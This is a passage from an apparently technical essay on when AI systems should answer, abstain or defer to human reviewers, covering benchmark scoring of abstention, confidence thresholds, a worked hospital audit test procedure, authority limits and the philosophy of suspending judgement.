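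Xie and colleagues' experiment on deferring to a slower model shows why the requests need to come in pairs. Two models always chose the fast answer, so they were perfectly consistent between wordings and right on half the requests without applying the rule. Another model, Intern, got 3 of the 128 requests that called for deferring right under one wording and 29 under the other.

Giving a model more information didn't reliably improve its decisions. For a question about the number of James Bond novels, the model Kev was given an estimated quality of 0.80 for the fast answer and 0.95 for the slow one, with a weighted cost of 0.10 for deferring. Deferring was worth 0.85 after subtracting that cost, which was more than the fast answer's 0.80, but Kev chose the fast answer. It deferred when it was given the two totals, but chose the fast answer again when the totals were replaced with the correct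 condition for deferring.

Ordinary code can make part of the decision. When Intern only classified the question and a fixed table turned the category into a choice, its success on pairs under the second wording rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. However, the share of listed cases that it wrongly sent to "Other" rose from 1.4% to 22.8%, because the table now turned its classification errors directly into wrong choices. The models in the main test had only about four billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. The test is practical to run on any model that has to follow such a rule.

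### How benchmarks price "I don't know"

A benchmark sets a value for abstaining, even if its designers didn't intend it to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks for language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. If a correct answer scores 1 and both an error and an abstention score 0, answering has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a developer who trains for the highest score has no reason to teach the model to abstain.

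Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A second gives the same answers to 70 of them, getting 56 right, and abstains on the rest. The first has higher accuracy over all 100 questions, 60% to 56%, but it got only 4 of the 30 extra questions right, or about 13%. The second model is therefore better if an abstention is worth more than about 0.13 of a correct answer.

The paper proposes that each question state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With probability p of being right, answering is worth

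p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With t = 0.75, the first model in the example scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, and the second scores 56 − 3 × 14 = 14.

This is Chow's rule again, with t as the value of abstaining. No single t is right for every use, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. Reporting scores at several values of t would let readers pick the one closest to their own use. Practice has been slow to change. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026) still counted accuracy among the dominant headline measures.

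Models don't necessarily follow a stated target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, awarding t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, which leads to the same confidence cut-off, t. Adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which should increase abstention, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the number, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is following the rule. Moon also reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

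Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using labelled examples, and compared it with t in ordinary code. The system then answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but there was little difference at the stricter targets. This worked when the labelled examples came from the same set of questions as the test. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and tested them on another, the system answered too often at t = 0.75 and scored below a policy of always abstaining.

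### A test procedure

The steps below use an invented hospital with 1,000 past audits. An agent completed each audit, and clinicians reviewed them all for the test. A correct audit earns 1 point, and each review subtracts 0.03 points.

| Agent's confidence | Share of audits | Right without review | Right after review | Advantage of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
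| Middle | 30% | 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Low | 20% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

1. Name the fallback. The hospital should write down who reviews an audit, what they see, how long they have and what their time is worth. "Human review" is too vague, because a clinician who sees the agent's verdict first may reach a different result from one who doesn't.

2. Measure both sides by confidence band. The fallback figures should come from people working as they would in practice, on cases from every band. It is worth splitting the bands further wherever the reviewers may have a particular weakness. If reviewing every case is too expensive, the hospital can review a random sample from each band.

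3. Compare the policy with always acting and never acting. Here always acting is worth 0.850 and reviewing everything is worth 0.845. A threshold that refers only the low band gives 0.840, which is worse than both. Referring the low and middle bands gives 0.855, and referring only the middle band gives 0.865. The choice between the last two depends on 200 low-confidence audits. If agent and reviewers disagree about correctness on 30% of those, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about 0.04, nearly as large as the advantage itself. The hospital could reasonably use the simpler threshold until it has more data.

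4. Freeze the rule. This includes the threshold, the agent, its tools and the exact wording of its instructions. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated target, and it answered 1% of questions at t = 0.75. When the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words, it answered more than 93%.

5. Test the frozen rule on new cases. The lower end of the confidence range for the gain should be above zero, not just the estimate. If the hospital chose to refer the middle band, the expected gain over always acting is 0.015 per audit. Confirming a gain of that size at the 95% level would take about 560 new audits, if agent and reviewers disagree on 16% of the referred ones. Chatrath and colleagues add that several runs on one case don't count as several cases, and that audits of the same patient belong together in the calculation. If the rule fails, adjusting it on the same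 cases and testing again doesn't count either. Any change needs a fresh set.

6. Repeat after drift. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much work they require. If only the reliability target or the price of review changes, the hospital can recalculate from its saved records. If the definition of a correct audit changes, it may be able to score the saved runs again. A new model, new tools or a different mix of patients means running the agent again on new cases. New reviewers, or old ones with twice the workload, call for new measurements of the fallback even if the agent hasn't changed. Since drift can happen without anyone announcing it, the hospital should keep reviewing a small random sample of the audits that the agent handles alone.

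## Where the four practices differ

The common rule uses two values and a cost for each case, and a hospital that follows the test procedure can measure all three. The practices also differ in ways those measurements don't capture: what a non-answer means, who may decide a case, who is responsible for the decision, and whether handing a case over means being undecided about it.

### When "it can't be determined" is the right answer

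If abstention means giving no answer, it is unclear whether "indeterminate" counts as abstention when the evidence leaves a question open and "indeterminate" is the correct response. The hospital audits that Chatrath and colleagues used come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which allows four verdicts: yes, no and two kinds of "indeterminate". "Lack of data" applies when evidence the auditor needs is missing from the record or unreliable. "Medically ambiguous" applies when the evidence is there but doesn't support a single defensible interpretation. The correct verdict is one of the two "indeterminate" kinds in 150 of the 750 cases, so counting every "indeterminate" as a failure to answer would misclassify the correct verdict in a fifth of the benchmark.

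Chatrath and colleagues therefore separate the verdict from the decision to escalate it. Suppose the audit asks whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan, but nobody measured her creatinine after the scan. Suppose also that 20% of such patients develop an injury, and that a clinician's review is right 96% of the time but carries a penalty of 0.03. The agent's work should then go to review if its chance of being right is below 0.93 (0.96 minus 0.03).

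A system limited to "yes" or "no" would answer "no" with a confidence of 0.80, and the case would go to the clinician. She couldn't fill the gap in the record either, because a blood sample from last March can't be taken now. A system that can also answer "lack of data" could give that answer with a confidence of 0.95, and the policy would accept it. If the system were only 60% sure that the blood value was missing, because it might be in a note the system hadn't opened, the case should go to review, where the clinician might well find the value.

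The common formula covers all of this if p(x) is the chance that the verdict is right, not the chance that the patient was healthy.

Tests don't always distinguish between recognizing that a question can't be answered from the information given and simply not knowing the answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asks models physics questions about videos, and its automated judge counts both "cannot be determined" and "I don't know" as abstention, so both get the same mark. *RefusalBench* (2025) expects a more specific response. One of its questions asks whether a car is expensive, and the context gives the price as $35,000 but no standard of comparison. The correct output is a refusal code for questions that aren't factual.

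*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for decision models, which score a list of possible answers in one pass instead of writing text. On knowledge questions, the paper's model can have "I don't know" on its list, and it learns in training when to choose that option. Separately, the application that uses the model can defer any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, and can change that threshold at any time without retraining. On one leaderboard's sample, a threshold of 0.8 kept 68% of answers, of which 95.0% were right. A threshold of 0.9 kept 56%, of which 97.4% were right.

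"I don't know" also differs from "lack of data". The developers set the training target for "I don't know" according to whether an earlier version of the model got the question right and how confident it was, so the option means that this model lacks knowledge that someone else may have. "Lack of data" is a claim about the record, so whether it is true does not depend on who reads the record.

This matters when the caller applies a threshold. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.95, a rule that accepts any output above 0.9 will accept it, and the case will end without an answer. Allahyar and colleagues suggest that an application could accept "I don't know" when the model selects it and defer any other answer below the threshold. That makes sense if nobody better informed is available. If an expert is available, a confident "I don't know" is a good reason to send her the case,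 but a confident "lack of data" is a good reason not to.

Escalation can also be one of the answers a model chooses from. In one example, a parcel has arrived damaged, and the model gives a refund a probability of 0.64, a replacement 0.21, escalation 0.11 and a request for more information 0.04. With a threshold of 0.8, the caller would send this case to a person because no answer reaches the threshold, even though the model gives escalation a probability of only 0.11. If the model had given escalation 0.95, the caller would accept that answer, and the case would still go to a person. A log that recorded only "escalated" would not show which of the two reasons applied.

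In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) deliberately uses one answer as both verdict and referral. The model answers yes, no or "TBD", and "TBD" means both that the evidence is insufficient and that the case should go to a fallback, such as a reviewer or a search for more evidence. This is convenient when somebody can find more evidence. In the CT audit, it could send the clinician a case for which she can't find any.

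Chatrath and colleagues expected this kind of merger to waste reviewers' time. To test it, they sent every indeterminate verdict to review, whatever its confidence, and applied the usual threshold to the rest. This rule sent fewer cases to review than the threshold alone, an average of 48.9% compared with 53.0%. The agents' indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, against 76% for yes and no verdicts, so reviewing them was often worthwhile. Chatrath and colleagues still object to the rule's design because it can never accept an indeterminate verdict. They say it did well here only because those verdicts happened to be unreliable.

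Chatrath and colleagues also argue that a threshold that ignores the type of verdict discards no useful information, but this doesn't follow from the fact that confidence helps to separate right from wrong verdicts within each type. "Yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%, while "medically ambiguous" verdicts were right 34% of the time, with an average of 80%. The same stated confidence therefore probably corresponds to quite different chances of being right for the two types. In the general formula, p(x) can depend on both the verdict and the confidence, and Chatrath and colleagues expect a rule that used both to do better than one that used either alone.

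### Cases the system may not decide

Suppose a bank lets an automated system approve loans of up to €50,000, and a customer requests €60,000. The system has a 99% chance of making the right decision, and a loan officer has a 95% chance. Ignoring the officer's time, the advantage of acting is 0.04, but the system should still hand the case to the officer because it isn't authorized to approve a loan that large.

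The bank could apply a penalty of, say, 0.2 whenever the system acts without permission. That would stop it here, but the system would still exceed its authority on a request where the advantage of acting was 0.3. If the bank raised the penalty until no advantage could outweigh it, the penalty would have the same effect as a prohibition.

The limit is simpler to write as a constraint. The selector must set s(x) = 0 for every loan above €50,000, and it maximises system value over the remaining loans. The bank should still estimate the advantage of acting on the forbidden loans, because this is the value lost to the limit. If 5% of requests are above the limit and the average advantage on them is 0.04, the limit reduces system value by an average of 0.002 per request. The bank can use that figure when it reviews the limit, but the system can't use it as a reason to approve a particular loan.

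Chatrath and colleagues constrain a policy's overall results with a reliability target and an optional cap on losses, whereas a limit on authority applies to each case separately. They leave legal and regulatory requirements to the organisation, which may write them into the workflow's definition.

Other researchers have proposed referral rules that don't depend on low confidence. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) presents a system for financial agents in which the institution's rules, and not only uncertainty, can lead to no action. Chandrasekaran suggested sending even confident answers to review when other signals indicate that the context is sensitive, but did not test the idea.

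Authority also restricts the choice of fallback. A stronger model might judge the €60,000 loan more accurately than the loan officer, but it has no more right to approve it than the first system had. Any better predictor can serve as the expert when accuracy is the only concern, but if the system lacks permission to decide, the case has to go to somebody who has it.

A robot in the off-switch game gains nothing by asking the human if it is already certain what she wants, but the bank's system has to ask no matter how certain it is.

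Sometimes a system's authority determines what counts as acting. If a loan above the limit isn't binding without an officer's signature, the system can only recommend approval. Then u_act(x) is the value of an unsigned recommendation, which may be close to zero, and the ordinary formula gives the right result without a constraint. Whoever estimates u_act(x) has to know the bank's rules, because data on the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal them.

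So the formula can account for authority, but only after someone has decided by other means which actions the system may take. In testing, it also makes sense to separate the referrals that the limit forces from those that the selector chooses. If large loans are easy to judge, counting them with the selector's referrals will raise the officers' accuracy on referred cases and make the selector's choices look more useful than they are.

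### Who answers for the decision

Chatrath and colleagues describe learning to defer as a way to allocate responsibility between a model and a later decision-maker. In that literature, responsibility usually means the job of deciding the case. It can also mean having to answer for the decision afterwards, and the four practices differ a good deal in this second sense.

When a system defers a scan to a radiologist, the patient can ask her to explain her decision, and the hospital can ask whether she took enough care. A reviewer who approves an agent's audit is accountable for having checked it, even though she didn't do the audit herself. If a system abstains and nobody takes up the question, there is no decision to account for, and the user can see that she has no answer.

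Responsibility is harder to assign when a system falls back to a default. When a film service shows a subscriber its popularity list, nobody has considered what she in particular might want. Whoever chose the list and the threshold is responsible for the policy, but made no decision about her. This hardly matters with films, but if a benefits office used the same design to refuse every claim its system couldn't assess, claimants would have good reason to ask who had looked at their cases.

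A value function can capture part of this. Suppose the default and a caseworker would both refuse the same claims, but the caseworker gives reasons, which help claimants correct mistakes on appeal. The final results are then better with the caseworker, and u_fallback(x) can include the improvement.

Suppose that even the appeals would turn out the same. The formula would rank the default higher because it saves the caseworker's wages. Somebody who believes that a claimant is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it would disagree, and measuring the results further couldn't settle the argument. The designer could add a bonus for decisions made by an accountable person, but a large enough saving would outweigh it. As with authority, a constraint that only people may serve as the fallback for certain decisions seems to express this view better.

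An organisation can meet that constraint in name only. Chatrath and colleagues, citing Ben Green's 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, note that such oversight can give false assurance if reviewers can't do the checking. If a hospital gives a clinician twenty seconds for each audit, she may take the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. Her measured accuracy on referred cases therefore helps to assign responsibility as well as to calculate system value. If she rarely catches the agent's errors under those conditions, it is unfair to hold her responsible for them, and the hospital should answer for the arrangement.

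### Withholding action and suspending judgement

People often describe an abstaining system as one that suspends judgement. Philosophers usually treat suspension as a third attitude alongside belief and disbelief, which requires more than lacking the other two. A rock that has no belief about tomorrow's weather, for example, has not suspended judgement about it.

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that suspension is an attitude towards a question, such as whether it will rain, rather than towards the proposition that it will rain. Her main claim is that a person suspends judgement about a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Inquiring here doesn't have to involve actively gathering evidence, but it does require having the question on one's research agenda, with the aim of answering it and some sensitivity to information that bears on it.

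Friedman argues for each direction of this claim separately. To show that inquiry involves suspension, Friedman points out that it is odd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won". A person can be in that state, for example if she has momentarily forgotten that she knows, but something has gone wrong. According to Friedman, someone who is curious about a question treats it as open, while someone who knows the answer treats it as closed, and "suspension" is the natural name for treating a question as open.

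The argument that suspending judgement involves inquiry is more tentative. It rests partly on the claim that the two become inappropriate at the same time. Once a person realises that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, she shouldn't investigate or suspend judgement about what colour it was.

By this standard, a selective policy can hand over a case without anybody suspending judgement. A claim checker that returns no verdict may move on to the next claim without keeping the question open. The film service shows its popularity list without having an attitude to any question. Deferral and escalation come closer to suspending judgement because a doctor or reviewer takes up the question, but she is then the one inquiring, and the system has finished with the case.

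Schuster (2024) similarly concludes in *Abstaining Machine Learning* that a classifier with a confidence threshold does not suspend judgment on the question it was given, such as which breed of dog is in a picture. It first answers that question, and a separate step then checks whether the answer is certain enough, so the abstention is a response to the question of certainty. If people label some training pictures "abstention", for instance because they are blurred, the system does respond to the original question, but abstention becomes one more possible answer. Schuster finds the closest match to ordinary suspension in systems that learn to abstain without such labels, from a training loss of 1 for an error and a smaller value, such as 0.2, for abstaining.

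This difference may not affect which cases the system abstains on. As Schuster notes, the best rule under that loss is Chow's, so a perfectly trained system of this kind would abstain on the same cases as a well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.8. The difference may matter more for explanation. In one experiment Schuster describes, researchers smudged a tenth of the training images and gave those images random labels. The system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map identified the smudge as the reason. A system with a threshold added afterwards can report that its confidence was too low, but it has not learned to connect any feature of the image with abstaining.

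Some philosophers have derived thresholds for belief in much the same way as Chow derived his threshold for answering. Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst, for example, start from the values of true and false beliefs. Let a true belief be worth R, a false belief −W, and having no belief 0. Believing something that has probability p is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is positive exactly when

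p > W / (R + W).

If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.8. Chow's rule has the same form. Compared with abstaining, which carries a penalty of d, a correct answer gains d and an error loses 1 − d. Putting R = d and W = 1 − d into the formula gives a threshold of 1 − d. Carl Hempel had earlier, in effect, counted the gain from truth and the loss from error as equal, which gives a threshold of one half. Isaac Levi had also earlier added a value for information, weighed against the risk of error.

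Belief and action are different decisions, even though they share a form. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Schuster mentions lotteries as a standard case for suspending judgement about whether a ticket will win, because chance decides the result. A classifier with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining should still answer "it will lose" for every ticket and accept one error in 1,000. A person who believed this of each ticket would have inconsistent beliefs, because they would also have to believe that one ticket will win.

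The values that go into the two thresholds also differ, which is why a person can suspend judgement and act. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of bacterial meningitis. With a belief threshold of 0.8, she should believe neither that he has it nor that he doesn't, and she orders a test because the question is open. Whether to give antibiotics before the result arrives depends on the harm from each mistake. Allahyar and colleagues give the usual rule for such choices, which is to say yes when the probability is at least

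cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed infection is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the cut-off is 0.02, and she should start treatment at once.

A person can also believe something and still refer the case. A pharmacist might be 95% sure that she has filled a prescription correctly, well above the same belief threshold. If a colleague's check would raise the chance that it is right to 99%, and asking for it subtracts 0.01 from the value of the outcome, she should ask, because asking is worth 0.98 and handing over the medicine at once is worth 0.95.

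Friedman might see a problem if the pharmacist *knew*, and didn't just believe, that the prescription was right. On Friedman's account, there is always something epistemically inappropriate about inquiring into a question whose answer one knows, although double-checking may be appropriate in other ways. But here the colleague does the inquiring, and he doesn't know the answer yet. Flamini (2024) rejects part of Friedman's picture and argues that one thing we call suspension is a mental act compatible with belief. On that view, the pharmacist could perhaps suspend judgement while still believing that the prescription is right.

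Whichever account is correct, her reason for asking depends on the colleague and on how much his time is worth. If the value of the time he spends checking rose from 0.01 to 0.05, she should hand over the medicine without asking him, even though she would have no more reason than before to think the prescription was right.
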